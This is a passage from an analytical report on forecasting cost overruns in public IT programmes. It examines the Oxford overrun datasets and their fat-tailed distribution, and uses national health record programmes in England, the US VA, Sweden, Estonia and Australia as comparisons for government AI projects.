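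Cantarelli and colleagues conclude in their review that substantial evidence supports reference class forecasting, although many of the favourable studies cover few projects or a narrow field. Almost all of this evidence comes from construction, transport and energy. The review cites a 2017 literature survey that found no statistically validated test outside engineering. It also mentions a model that uses an algorithm to pick similar past IT projects, but gives no results for it. There seems to be no published test of reference class forecasting on large public IT projects.

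The closest evidence comes from Jørgensen and Sjøberg's work on small software tasks. They asked 13 software professionals to estimate the effort for a series of tasks and to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the actual effort. The professionals learned the true figure after each task, yet on the last five tasks their ranges contained it only 68% of the time. Ranges the researchers built from each person's earlier errors contained it 82% of the time. These were also about twice as wide, which suggests that the professionals' main fault was overconfidence. On a separate set of 145 tasks, 90% ranges built from past errors contained the actual effort 85% of the time.

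Software research also gives a reason to keep the inside view. Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, reviewed 16 studies and found that experts' estimates were on average more accurate than those of formal models in ten of them. Those models weren't reference class forecasts, but the result suggests that experts know useful things about a project that formal models don't include. A sensible compromise is to start with the experts' estimate, then use the past record to correct it and set the range around it.

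### Bias or complexity

Researchers disagree about why projects overrun. Flyvbjerg mainly blames optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation, while Love, Ika and others stress complexity, changes of scope and honest error. In 2018 Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui described Flyvbjerg's findings as "fake news". Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied with a long list of what they considered statistical errors in the critique.

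In that reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that changes of scope raise costs, but ask why planners underestimate those changes in project after project. They repeat Flyvbjerg's earlier argument that honest errors would roughly balance out, and point out that 86% of the transport projects in their data overran. In one of Love's own samples, 55 of 58 projects did. They also cite planners who admitted in interviews that they had lowered cost estimates to please politicians.

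The interviews show that misrepresentation happens, but not how often. Lopsided errors are weaker evidence of it than Flyvbjerg suggests, because a planner who honestly overlooks a task always underestimates.

The critics point out that the original experiments on optimism tested individuals, whereas teams estimate large projects. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups were more optimistic than individuals about when they would finish. The critics have stronger evidence in studies that found no optimism, or even pessimism, in project estimates. Ika, Love and Pinto have since argued that bias and error both contribute, which seems most plausible.

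Flyvbjerg and many of his critics disagree partly because they measure cost overruns from different baselines. Flyvbjerg starts from the decision to build, and these critics start from the signing of the contract, when planners know much more. Andalib and Mills, in *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, cite 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally large overruns, whose costs rose by about 350% during early planning and about 45% during the work itself. They think that bias, where it matters, acts mostly in the early phase. An AI programme that a minister has announced but not yet approved is still in that phase, so uplifts measured from final approval are probably too small for it.

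The basic correction is the same whichever side is right, but the dispute affects which past projects to choose. If complexity is the main cause, the forecaster should match projects on features such as the number of systems they connect to. If bias is the main cause, who wrote the estimates and what they stood to gain matter more.

Officials who know that somebody will add 40% to their estimate can lower it beforehand, which makes the old uplift too small. Flyvbjerg expected the method to achieve little where politics was the main source of error. Kahneman told Park that it would help there too, provided that an independent body did the check. In Britain, the estimate for a large AI programme may already include an uplift, so a forecaster who adds another without asking could count the same risk twice.

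## How often IT projects overrun, and by how much

The typical public IT project finishes close to its approved budget, but a minority cost several times the estimate. This finding comes from the largest datasets on the subject, which Flyvbjerg, Alexander Budzier and their colleagues at Oxford assembled. The average overruns quoted from this work range from 27% to 110%, probably in part because some samples happened to contain more extreme cases than others.

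### Three Oxford studies

With support from the consultancy McKinsey, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) examined 1,355 public sector projects in *Overspend?*. Their data came from freedom of information requests to 26 US federal departments, reports by GAO and similar bodies abroad, and agencies' project documents. The projects had an average budget of $130 million and an average duration of 35 months. The typical project finished on budget and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% went more than 25% over budget, and the typical project in that group exceeded its budget by 130%. If costs had followed a bell curve, the researchers would have expected fewer than 1% of projects to fall outside a range from 30% under budget to 25% over.

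A typical cost close to the budget does not show that projects delivered what was planned. Budzier and Flyvbjerg also found that half of all public IT projects had their budgets cut in the previous four years, by an average of 75%. A project that loses three quarters of its budget will have a low cost ratio and will probably deliver much less than planned.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers a much larger sample of mostly smaller projects. Of the 5,392 projects, which finished between 2002 and 2014, 4,677 had both an estimated and an actual cost. About half came from US federal agencies and the rest from companies that agreed to share their records. The average ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8 and the median was 1.0. For public projects the average was 2.1 and the median 1.0, against 1.4 and 0.9 for private ones. The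 highest ratio, about 280, was for customising a workflow system, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared IT with 22 other types of project and found that IT had the fattest tail. A **fat tail** means that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Percival's summary of the paper, *When IT Projects Go Wild*, reports that 41% of the 5,360 IT projects went over budget and 18% went more than 50% over. Those 18% overran by 453% on average, costing about five and a half times their estimates.

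Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, list results for the same 23 types.

| Type of project | Number | Average cost ratio | Share with a ratio above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% |

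IT projects go badly over budget less often than rail projects, but their average overrun is nearly twice as high because those that do go badly over exceed their budgets by much more. The table also supports Percival's figure of 453%. If 18% of IT projects cost an average of 5.5 times their estimates, and the average for all IT projects was 1.73 times, the rest must have averaged about 0.9 times. That is plausible, since most of them finished at or below budget.

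### The arithmetic of the tail

With a bell curve, each further step away from the average is much less likely than the one before. With a **power law**, doubling the cost ratio always cuts the probability by the same factor, however extreme the ratio already is. The 2022 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to the projects that cost more than twice their estimates:

P(ratio above x, given that it is above 2) = (x/2)^−1.3

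The 1.3 is the **tail exponent**, which measures how fast extreme outcomes become rarer. Doubling the ratio multiplies the probability of exceeding it by 2^−1.3, or 0.41. So about 41% of the projects that pass a ratio of 2 also pass 4, and about 41% of those pass 8.

To get the probability for a newly approved project, the forecaster multiplies this by the share of all projects that pass 2. In the 2022 data that was 495 of 4,677, or 10.6%. The paper's figure for the tail, 26.5%, is two and a half times as high because it is a share of only the 1,870 projects that went over budget, as Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) explain in *Author's clarification*.

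The overall average cost ratio of 1.8 confirms the lower figure, 10.6%. In a power law with this exponent, projects with a ratio above 2 average 2 × 1.3/0.3, or about 8.7. If they made up 26.5% of the sample, they would contribute 2.3 to the overall average, which is more than the whole. At 10.6%, they contribute 0.9, so about one project in ten accounts for roughly half of the average cost ratio.

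In McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects*, which uses a later version of the same database, 14% of public projects and 7% of private ones went at least 100% over budget, a ratio of 2 or more. The table uses these shares as starting points and applies the 2022 exponent to both.

| Cost ratio above | All IT projects (2022 data) | Public projects (starting from 14%) |
|---|---|---|
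| 2 | 10.6% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 1.7% |

McKinsey also found that 4% of public projects went 400% over, a ratio of 5. The formula gives 4.3%, a good match, though not an independent test. For private projects the same calculation gives about 2%, while McKinsey found 1%, so the private tail may be thinner.

The last row is probably too low, because the projects with ratios above 10 lie above the fitted line. The exponent is also uncertain, and it varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 when the researchers repeatedly resampled their data. The share of all projects with ratios above 10 would be 0.9% with an exponent of 1.5 and 1.8% with an exponent of 1.1.

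Schedule overruns have a thinner tail than cost overruns. For the 962 projects with dates, the equivalent exponent was 2.3, so the probability of exceeding a given ratio of actual to planned duration falls to about a fifth when that ratio doubles. A forecaster should therefore expect fewer projects to take five times as long as planned than to cost five times as much.

### An average that doesn't settle

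The 2022 and 2025 papers report exponents on different scales. The 2022 paper's figure, 2.3, is for the density, the curve that shows how common each ratio is. The probability of exceeding a given ratio falls more slowly, with an exponent one lower, 1.3. The 2025 paper uses this second scale, and its exponent for IT is 0.92, according to Percival, so the 2022 figure to compare with it is 1.3.

The difference matters because a power law with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite mean, so the average of a sample never settles as more projects are added. With an exponent of 0.92, a sample ten times as large will typically have a highest ratio about 12 times as high. Because the highest ratio grows faster than the number of projects, it keeps pulling the average up. With an exponent of 1.3, the highest ratio grows only about sixfold and the average does settle, but slowly.

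If the underlying mean overrun is infinite, it is unsafe to budget for the average overrun across dozens of past projects, because a single new project can overspend by more than all the earlier ones together.

Percentiles are still usable. Since 18% of IT projects exceeded a ratio of 1.5, the P80 for this record is just below 1.5, whatever the exponent. But the P80 doesn't show how far the worst fifth of projects will overrun.

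There is good reason to doubt that the mean is infinite. An exponent of 0.92 can't describe all IT overruns. If it applied from a ratio of 1 upwards, 69% of the projects that went over budget would have gone more than 50% over, but the published shares of 41% and 18% imply about 45%. Yet Flyvbjerg and colleagues define the tail in these 11,011 projects as everything above a ratio of 1. The 0.92 probably reflects the most extreme projects.

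The 2022 results support the same conclusion. The exponent fell below 1 only when the researchers started the fit at a ratio between about 7 and 19, and their main formula implies that only about 95 of the 4,677 projects had ratios above 7. Their statement that the average IT overrun "does not exist" therefore depends on roughly 2% of the sample. The 2024 review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* lists IT overruns, along with deaths in major earthquakes, as a case where the exponent can be 1 or less, but it cites the 2022 paper for this and adds no new data.

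In practice, a government would also cancel most projects long before they cost 50 times the estimate, which limits the losses. But even if the average were finite, it would be a poor guide because it depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 1.5, projects that cost more than twice their estimates average 6 times their estimates, and with an exponent of 1.1 they average 22 times. Both exponents are within one standard deviation of the 2022 estimate. The probabilities in the table change much less, so a forecaster should rely on them instead of the mean.

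### Why a few projects run so far over

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on each other. If a pensions agency changes how its new database stores dates, for example, the engineers may also have to change the payment software, the letters to pensioners and the link to the tax office. Each of those changes can force others. The researchers compare this with a forest fire, where the damage from one lightning strike depends on how many trees stand close together.

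They tested the idea by simulating a system of 300 components, each of which should cost one unit. About half had no dependencies and most of the others had between one and five, but one was linked to 25 others and one to 75. In each of 5,000 runs, the simulation picked one component at random, gave it an overrun of up to 280 units, and added the same overrun to every component that depended on it, directly or through others. The total costs followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, close to the 1.3 in the real data.

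The simulation shows that dependencies could produce a fat tail, but not that they do in real projects. The researchers built the two highly connected components into it, though earlier studies of real systems had found similar ones, and they took the maximum of 280 from their own data. The simulated power law also begins at a ratio of about 29, while the real one begins at 2. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the mechanism on real projects. They also suggest that managers' efforts to contain the damage may achieve little, because the simulation included no such efforts and still resembled the real data. This inference is weak because the simulated and real ratios are so different.

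The explanation is still plausible, and a forecaster can apply it by counting how many connections a system has. A replacement payment system that exchanges data with 40 other systems could go badly wrong in many more ways than a chatbot that only reads public web pages. If the explanation is right, engineers could also reduce the risk by splitting a system into parts that depend less on each other.

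### What the data leave out

The most important omission from the 2022 study is cancelled projects, which it left out because organisations rarely record how they ended. Its probabilities therefore apply only to projects that finished. They exclude failures such as Britain's plan to pay benefits by card at post offices, which began with a £1 billion contract in May 1996 and which the government abandoned in May 1999. By then the project was forecast to finish three years late and 30% over budget, according to *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013).

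Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that including cancelled projects would make the results worse. It would lower the share of projects that deliver, but a project that ministers stop early can have spent little compared with its estimate, so the forecaster needs a separate probability of cancellation. *Double Whammy* cites cancellation rates of 13% to 29% from the software researcher Capers Jones. If the chance of cancellation is 20%, and 89.4% of finished projects cost no more than twice the estimate, the chance that a project finishes within that limit is 0.8 × 89.4%, or about 72%.

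The researchers contacted 367 firms for the private-sector data, and only 29 agreed to take part. Firms that keep good records and are willing to show them probably manage projects better than most. This bias affects the public figures less because the law required federal agencies to release their records. But those figures mostly describe the American federal government and may not apply to a city council or a ministry elsewhere.

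The newest projects in the 2022 study finished in 2014. Overruns didn't change significantly over the 13 years it covers, which is some reason to think the record isn't out of date. But the data don't distinguish projects built in short cycles from those that followed one long plan, so a shift towards short cycles since 2014 could have changed the odds of an overrun.

Most of the projects were also small. The median estimated cost was $0.7 million, or $1.7 million for public projects, far below the tens of millions at which a public IT project is usually considered large. The researchers split the sample into three groups by estimated cost and found no significant difference between their tails. But with a median that low, the top group probably starts at a few million dollars, so $5 million and $500 million projects would fall in the same group.

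How a study measures project size can also bias its comparison of large and small projects. Suppose an agency estimates a project at $1 million and it ends up costing $10 million. The project counts as small if a researcher sorts by estimated cost and large if they sort by actual cost. Sorting by actual cost therefore makes large projects look worse, and sorting by estimated cost makes small ones look worse, even if size has no effect. Jørgensen has argued that this artefact explains part of the disagreement between studies of project size. Because the 2022 study sorted by estimated cost, it could have missed a real tendency for large projects to do worse.

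The evidence on whether longer projects overrun more is also mixed. *Overspend?* reports that each extra year adds 4.2 percentage points to the average overrun, while McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value*, which also used Oxford data, gives 15% a year. The 2022 study found no significant difference between short and long projects, but McKinsey's later article again reports that overruns on public projects grow with planned duration. A forecaster has some reason to expect a six-year programme to overrun by more than a two-year one, but no reliable figure for the difference.

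Some of the overruns also come from how projects are chosen. Jørgensen has pointed out that picking the lowest of several bids causes the same bias as a finance ministry funding the projects that look cheapest. The Oxford researchers avoid the effect of low bids by measuring from final approval, but they can't remove the effect of the ministry's choice.

Finally, the cost ratio excludes damage outside the project. The clothing company Levi Strauss budgeted less than $5 million for a new IT system. When it switched over, it had to close its three American distribution centres for a week and took a $192.5 million charge against its earnings (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011, *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*). A government payment system that fails at launch could do similar harm to the people who depend on it, and little of that harm would appear in its cost ratio.

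### The same data under different headlines

Many of the best-known statistics on IT overruns come from successive versions of the Oxford database, so citing several of them as separate confirmations mostly counts the same evidence again. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 2011 article covered 1,471 projects, 92% of them public. That is about 1,353 public projects, so the 1,355 in *Overspend?* are almost certainly the public part of the same sample. McKinsey's first article, written with the Oxford group, used more than 5,400 projects. The 2022 paper used 5,392, the 2025 paper used 5,360, and McKinsey's later article used more than 6,000.

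The average overrun rose from 27% in the 2011 article to between 73% and 80% in the later samples. A fat-tailed distribution of overruns would produce this kind of rise, because a larger sample includes more extreme projects, but the mix of projects also changed.

People also attribute to McKinsey an average overrun of 108% for public IT projects, but this is probably not a separate estimate from the one in the 2022 paper. The paper's averages of 2.1 for public projects and 1.4 for private ones are overruns of 110% and 40%. These closely fit McKinsey's finding that public overruns are nearly three times private ones.

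Some headline figures don't match the underlying numbers. McKinsey's first article calls 17% of IT projects "black swans" and defines large ones as those that go more than 200% over budget. In Flyvbjerg and Budzier's article, 200% was the average overrun for a group making up one in six projects. McKinsey seems to have treated that average as a minimum. Under the 2022 formula, only about 6% of projects go more than 200% over budget.

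Another popular figure, that one IT project in 200 meets its targets for budget, time and benefits, is unsuitable as a base rate for forecasts. It comes from McKinsey's later article, which also reports that 59% of projects stay within budget and 47% finish on time, but only one in 14, or 7%, does both. If the two results were independent, 28% would do both, and the share should be higher still because troubled projects tend to be both late and over budget. The lowest overlap possible with shares of 59% and 47% is 6%, so McKinsey's figures would mean that staying within budget almost rules out finishing on time. More likely, the shares come from different sets of projects, or McKinsey counted missing data as failure. The article notes that virtually none of the public projects measured their benefits afterwards.

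### The CHAOS reports and evidence from elsewhere

Before the Oxford studies, claims about failed IT projects usually came from the CHAOS reports by the Standish Group, an American research firm. In its 2010 figures, Standish classed 37% of projects as successful, 42% as challenged and 21% as failed, according to the review of earlier research in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's *Double Whammy*. The average cost overrun was 189% in the earliest survey in that review, 142% in 1996 and 46% in 2010.

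Academics have objected that Standish sampled too many failures, didn't explain how it collected its data and used biased categories. An organisation that adopts those categories can raise its success rate by padding every estimate, which makes its forecasts worse. The early averages also seem to cover only projects that overran, so they can't be compared with an average for all projects. The fall from 189% to 46% is therefore poor evidence that IT projects improved.

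Other research gives lower averages. Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002 and found average cost overruns of 33–34%, with six or seven projects in ten over budget. Many such surveys rely on managers' memories, and a small survey can easily miss the rare project that costs ten times its estimate.

The best evidence for the fat tail from outside the Oxford data comes from Eveleens and Verhoef, who used organisations' own records. In one organisation with 867 projects, the average cost was 286% over the estimate, while the median was 38% under it. In a second, the average was 16% over and the median 2% under. In a related study of 165 projects at another organisation, the average overrun was about zero. The Oxford pattern therefore appears in some other data but not all. If an agency has a long and complete record of its own projects, a forecaster should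 check it before assuming that the agency's tail is as fat as the Oxford one.

ESSU's *105 public sector ICT contract failures* (2007) covers 105 outsourced British public projects, including terminated ones, with contracts worth nearly £30 billion. It gives an average overrun of 30.5%. ESSU was looking for overruns, delays and terminations, so its list can't be used to estimate how often projects fail. Its average overrun is much lower than the 110% for all public projects in the 2022 data, even though it lists only troubled projects. These contracts were far larger, averaging nearly £300 million each, and a 30% overrun on a contract that size costs about £90 million. A ratio of 280 on a $1,500 job raises the Oxford average far more, but costs less than half a million dollars.

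## National health record programmes

England's National Programme for IT in the NHS is one of the best-known failures in public IT, but it wouldn't stand out in a list of cost ratios, because forecasts of its total cost fell from £12.7 billion in 2008 to under £10 billion in 2013. It failed on scope. Most hospitals never received the patient record systems that were its main purpose. Auditors followed the programme closely enough to show how it went wrong, which can't be learned from overrun figures.

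### The plan and the contracts

The Department of Health launched the programme in 2002 to change how the NHS in England used information. It wanted every patient to have two electronic records. The Summary Care Record would show key facts, such as allergies, to NHS staff anywhere in England. The Detailed Care Record would give the patient's GP and local hospitals the full medical history. The department also planned national services, including a broadband network, shared X-ray images and electronic booking of hospital appointments.

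The detailed records needed new software in almost every part of the NHS. In 2003 and 2004 the department signed five ten-year contracts with four suppliers, worth about £5 billion in total, according to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). BT took London, Fujitsu took the South, CSC took the North West and the West Midlands, and Accenture took the East and the North East. The suppliers had until the end of 2007 to put systems into every NHS trust (the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services) and most GP practices, and until 2010 to add the remaining functions.

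Two of the four suppliers had left by the middle of 2008. Accenture set aside $450 million for expected losses, and CSC took over its contracts. The Department of Health terminated Fujitsu's contract after the two sides failed to renegotiate it. Fujitsu wanted more money for what it called new requirements, but the department said most were repairs needed to make the system fit for purpose. The department paid Fujitsu £151 million for a first version in eight hospital trusts and the handover to BT. In its *Final benefits statement for programmes previously managed under the National Programme* (2013), the department estimated that the termination delayed work in the region by at least two years.

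### What the hospitals received

By March 2011, when every patient should already have had a full electronic record, the suppliers had delivered only a small share of the hospital systems.

| Kind of service | Systems in the original contracts | Still under contract in March 2011 | Delivered by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute hospital trusts | 171 | 122 | 19 |
| Community health services | 152 | 131 | 95 |
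| Mental health trusts | 58 | 56 | 21 |
| GP practices | 5,643 | 4,400 | 1,377 |
| Ambulance trusts | 11 | 6 | 6 |

These figures are from the National Audit Office. The number for acute hospitals may be 25, because the report's text and table differ on CSC's regions. CSC had also installed 81 interim systems in trusts that couldn't wait.

The department cut the scope much more than the price. In London it dropped every GP practice, the ambulance service and about half of the hospital systems, but saved only £73 million (7%) of £1,021 million, because it was paying BT to tailor the software to each hospital. BT received £9 million per site for systems that NHS bodies outside the programme had bought for under £2 million, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). The two prices may not cover the same work.

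CSC was far behind schedule, but the department couldn't press it hard because the department had broken its own promise to make 160 trusts available for CSC's record system, Lorenzo. By 2013 the department expected to pay £572 million for Lorenzo in just 22 trusts, or £26 million each, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013).

Progress reports gave little indication of how few hospitals had a working system. In May 2011 the department stated that 91% of the functions of the hospital software in London and the South had been shown to work, but this didn't mean that hospitals there had 91% of the functions. The figure also came from a new counting method, which the auditors thought risked overstating progress.

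### Dismantled in name

In September 2011 the government announced that it would dismantle the programme faster. It gave each part its own senior official and let hospitals choose their own systems, but kept the existing contracts. *NPfIT among 'worst contracting fiascos in history'* (National Health Executive, 2013) reported MPs' complaint that new governance was the only change the department could name. A forecasting question about whether ministers would "cancel" the programme would have been very hard to settle.

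Most of the national services survived. NHSmail replaced 1,482 local email services, and the Spine, a set of central services, let staff match records to the right patient. GPs could book hospital appointments and transfer records electronically. After hospitals switched to digital X-rays, the average time from starting a scan to finishing the report fell from 144 hours to 42. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in hospitals may have contributed.

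The programme's cost is harder to establish. The department had spent £6.4 billion by March 2011, when it expected the total to reach £11.4 billion. In 2013 it forecast a cost of £9.8 billion over the whole life of the systems. That forecast left out the future costs of Lorenzo and any payout in the legal dispute with Fujitsu, so the real total was probably higher. Some press reports had the estimate rising from £6.4 billion to £9.8 billion, but the first figure was money already spent. An early figure of £2.3 billion is a poor baseline for a ten-year programme because it covered only three years.

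### How the benefits came out above the costs

In June 2013 the department forecast that the programme would bring £10.7 billion in benefits over the systems' lifetimes and cost £9.8 billion. Three months later Richard Bacon, a member of the Public Accounts Committee, called it one of the "worst and most expensive contracting fiascos" in public sector history. Officials and MPs were using the same figures, but MPs looked at what had happened so far, while officials also counted what they expected by the 2020s.

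| Part of the programme | Cost to March 2012 | Benefits to March 2012 | Lifetime cost | Lifetime benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local care records | £3.5bn | £0.5bn | £5.4bn | £5.8bn |
| Shared X-ray images | £0.9bn | £0.9bn | £1.0bn | £1.1bn |
| Appointment booking | £0.3bn | £0.8bn | £0.3bn | £1.2bn |
| Other national services | £2.6bn | £1.4bn | £3.0bn | £2.6bn |
| Total (rounded) | £7.3bn | £3.7bn | £9.8bn | £10.7bn |

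About two-thirds of the benefits were still to come, and three-quarters of those depended on the local care records, the part that had gone worst. In London, the care records had produced £21 million of a forecast £861 million in benefits. A 13% shortfall in total future benefits would have pushed lifetime benefits below lifetime costs.

Even the £3.7 billion was partly an estimate. It included cash, staff time and gains to society, such as patients spending less time chasing referrals. According to Digital Health's *Trusts failed to report NPfIT benefits* (2013), most trusts' data was varied and incomplete, and where trusts hadn't reported benefits, officials extrapolated from those that had. Many of the models came from the business cases the Treasury had originally approved, so the forecast was still largely an inside view after a decade of evidence. The National Audit Office's *Review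 of the final benefits statement* found the method structured and logical but reported "very considerable uncertainty" over whether the benefits would arrive.

The MPs' reading is the better guide to whether the programme delivered what it promised. The department's figures are still useful because they show that the parts had very different results. Appointment booking had brought benefits worth almost £3 for every £1 spent, while the local care records had brought about 15p.

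### The US Veterans Affairs record system

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is on its fourth attempt to replace VistA, a record system more than 30 years old. It abandoned the first three over poor planning, high costs and missing functions. In 2017 it chose the commercial system that the US military was already installing, so that both departments' patient data would be in one place (Harris 2026, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, GAO testimony to Congress). The VA signed a $10 billion contract in 2018 with Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022.

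The first hospital started using the system in October 2020. VA added four more sites in 2022, but users reported problems with patient safety and reliability, and in April 2023 it halted the rollout. The rollout didn't resume until 2026, apart from one site shared with the military. Three medical centres in Indiana went live that August (Hughes, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 3 medical centers in Indiana*).

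VA expects to have 19 sites running by the end of 2026 and about 170 by 2031. It would therefore have to add about 151 sites in five years, or 30 a year, compared with 13 planned for 2026. *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that VA intends to double its pace in 2027. Even if it does, it would still have to complete about 31 sites a year from 2028 to 2031, far more than it has ever completed in a year.

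In August 2026 VA raised the ceiling on Oracle's contract to $27 billion without most of Congress knowing, according to Will (2026), in *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*. Estimates of the whole programme's cost vary more widely:

- VA's own earlier estimate was $16.1 billion, according to GAO testimony republished in OrangeSlices AI's *Electronic Health Record Modernization*.
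- The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, estimated $49.8 billion in 2022, of which $32.7 billion was for implementation.
- VA's deputy secretary gave about $48 billion in September 2026, of which $37 billion was for deployment.
- By November 2026 VA's estimate was $56.5 billion, and auditors were still waiting for the records behind it.

These totals cover different periods, so dividing the last by the first wouldn't give a proper cost ratio. But the outside institute's 2022 estimate was much closer to VA's current figures than VA's early estimate was.

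Clinicians' acceptance of the system is still in doubt. By August 2026 VA had not fully carried out 14 of GAO's 18 recommendations, including one for an independent assessment of how well the system works in hospitals, but GAO found that VA had recently deployed the system at several sites without critical or high-severity problems in testing. By early November the association of VA physicians and dentists had asked for a pause and independent safety reviews (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system*).

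### Programmes elsewhere

The US military began installing its version of the same product in 2017 and finished in March 2024, so the software alone can't explain VA's long halt. VA's patients generally have greater health needs than the wider population, which may make its hospitals harder to convert. The military's completed rollout also doesn't show that doctors are happy with the result.

In 2018, nine Swedish regions signed a contract with the supplier Cambio for a record system called Cosmic. Colliander (2026) reported in *Regionerna avstod vite på 375 miljoner* that the regions chose not to claim SEK 375 million in penalties when the system was late. An expert said this could be illegal. In May 2026, the national government ordered an analysis of the market for such systems, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regionernas upphandlingar av journalsystem har kartlagts och analyserats*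 (2026).

Estonia and Australia attempted an easier task because they left hospitals' own systems in place and built a national service to which hospitals and doctors send selected records.

| Programme | Aim | Cost and delay | Use and current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS, England | Replace local systems and link them nationally | Lifetime forecast of £9.8bn, with some costs left out; hospital records years late | National services widely used; few hospitals had the new records by 2011; dismantled |
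| Veterans Affairs, US | Replace VistA at about 170 sites | Contract ceiling up from $10bn to $27bn; rollout halted from 2023 to 2026 | Many early users dissatisfied; 19 sites expected by the end of 2026 |
| US military | Replace its record systems | Rollout took from 2017 to 2024 | Deployed throughout the military health system |
| Nine Swedish regions | Install a shared product, Cosmic | Late; regions waived SEK 375m in penalties | Penalties under dispute |
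| My Health Record, Australia | Give patients and doctors a shared online record | Opened in 2012; few people joined until enrolment became automatic in 2019 | About nine in ten people have a record, but many records hold little |
| Estonia | Link the records that providers already keep | Opened in 2008 | Running nationally; the law requires providers to send data |

Estonia's programme is usually considered a success, and its approach probably helped, but the country has only about 1.3 million people. Australia's programme shows why forecasters should check how often doctors open the records, since a government can create millions of records without doctors using them.

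The table can't give a failure rate because its cases are famous ones. The English programme became famous because it was huge and went badly, and Estonia's because it went well, while ordinary regional systems that arrive a year late get little coverage. The cases also aren't independent, since London hospitals, the VA and the US military all installed versions of the same product, Millennium. Famous cases are more useful for deciding what to check in a plan.

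### What the troubled programmes had in common

Hospitals often do the same work in different ways, which added heavily to the cost of both the English and American programmes. The NHS started with standard systems and then paid suppliers to adapt them. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee in 2011, called the "one-size-fits-all" approach unworkable. VA did almost the reverse, approving "highly localized designs" and later moving to national standards, according to an Oracle presentation described in *Oracle breakdown of VA EHRM contract increase released by House panel* (Will, 2026). Oracle has an obvious interest in blaming its customer, but VA's own contract documents also cite extensive customisation for individual sites. The number of sites and the differences between them therefore seem to matter more than whether officials favour a standard or a local design.

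Both governments also signed contracts before they knew what they needed. The dispute with Fujitsu was about whether changes were new work or repairs, and Oracle and Congress are now having much the same argument. In 2022 an Oracle executive told senators that the company would cover costs above the original $10 billion if they came from performance and workflow problems. Oracle now says the cost increase pays for work outside the original scope. For example, the number of veterans' records it supports has risen from 8 million to 26.1 million, and it still does maintenance work that VA was supposed to take over. When a government signs a contract before settling its requirements, the contract price is a poor baseline for forecasting the final cost.

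Clinicians had too little influence over systems they would have to use all day. The Public Accounts Committee concluded that the Department of Health could have avoided some of the waste by consulting health professionals earlier. It also doubted that David Nicholson, the official responsible for the programme, had been able to give it enough attention alongside his other duties. In 2020 GAO found that VA didn't always involve key hospital staff in decisions about setting up the system. Six years later VA still hadn't shown that it had fixed this.

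The supplier's contract covers only part of the cost. By early 2025 VA had committed $13.84 billion to its programme, of which $5.85 billion, or 42%, was for the record system contract. The rest was for networks and equipment, programme management and the health service's own work. In England, auditors expected local NHS bodies to spend £2.3 billion on introducing the new record systems, on top of £4.7 billion for the suppliers. Local costs are therefore large, but these figures don't show how much officials had underestimated them at the start. In 2011 the Department of Health couldn't tell MPs what it would cost local bodies to connect their different systems, although it put the overall cost of making them work together at £220 million or more.

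Auditors and MPs identified these causes after the programmes were in trouble, when faults are easy to find. Successful programmes may have had some of the same faults. The explanations are still credible because they recur in two countries and several appear in officials' admissions or contract documents. But they don't justify a precise adjustment, such as adding 20 percentage points to the chance of failure when clinicians weren't consulted.

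### Which AI programmes are comparable

Health record programmes are a fair comparison for AI that works inside a record system. About $600 million of the increase in Oracle's contract with VA is for modernising the technology, including an assistant called the Clinical AI Agent. Oracle ran a free pilot at several medical centres, and its spokesperson says that VA then decided to include the agent in future deployments. Hospitals can't use the agent until they have the record system. If, to use invented numbers, the rollout has a 25% chance of finishing by 2031, and clinicians have an 80% chance of using the agent regularly once they have it, the chance of regular use at all sites by then is only 20%, despite the promising pilot.

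They are also a fair comparison for a shared data platform, which combines records from many organisations so that AI can analyse them. Each hospital has to put its data into a common form and keep sending it, usually at some cost to itself and for benefits that may go to others. If the platform leaves local systems in place, Estonia and Australia are closer comparisons than the English care records. Incomplete data and low use are then bigger concerns than whether the platform will open.

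National health record programmes are a poor comparison for licensed assistants and public chatbots. An agency can buy an assistant for 1,000 staff, see whether they use it and stop paying if they don't, without moving old records or closing another system. The programmes are also a poor comparison for systems that score or decide cases, where the main danger is a wrong decision about a person.

The digital imaging part of the English programme is a better comparison than the whole programme for an AI tool with one narrow hospital job, such as reading X-rays. Digital images replaced film without requiring hospitals to reorganise all their records, and one trust in Nottingham stopped using film for 80% of its images within two weeks. Yet after years of use, the estimated benefits of digital imaging had only about matched its costs.

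## Automated decisions in benefits and tax

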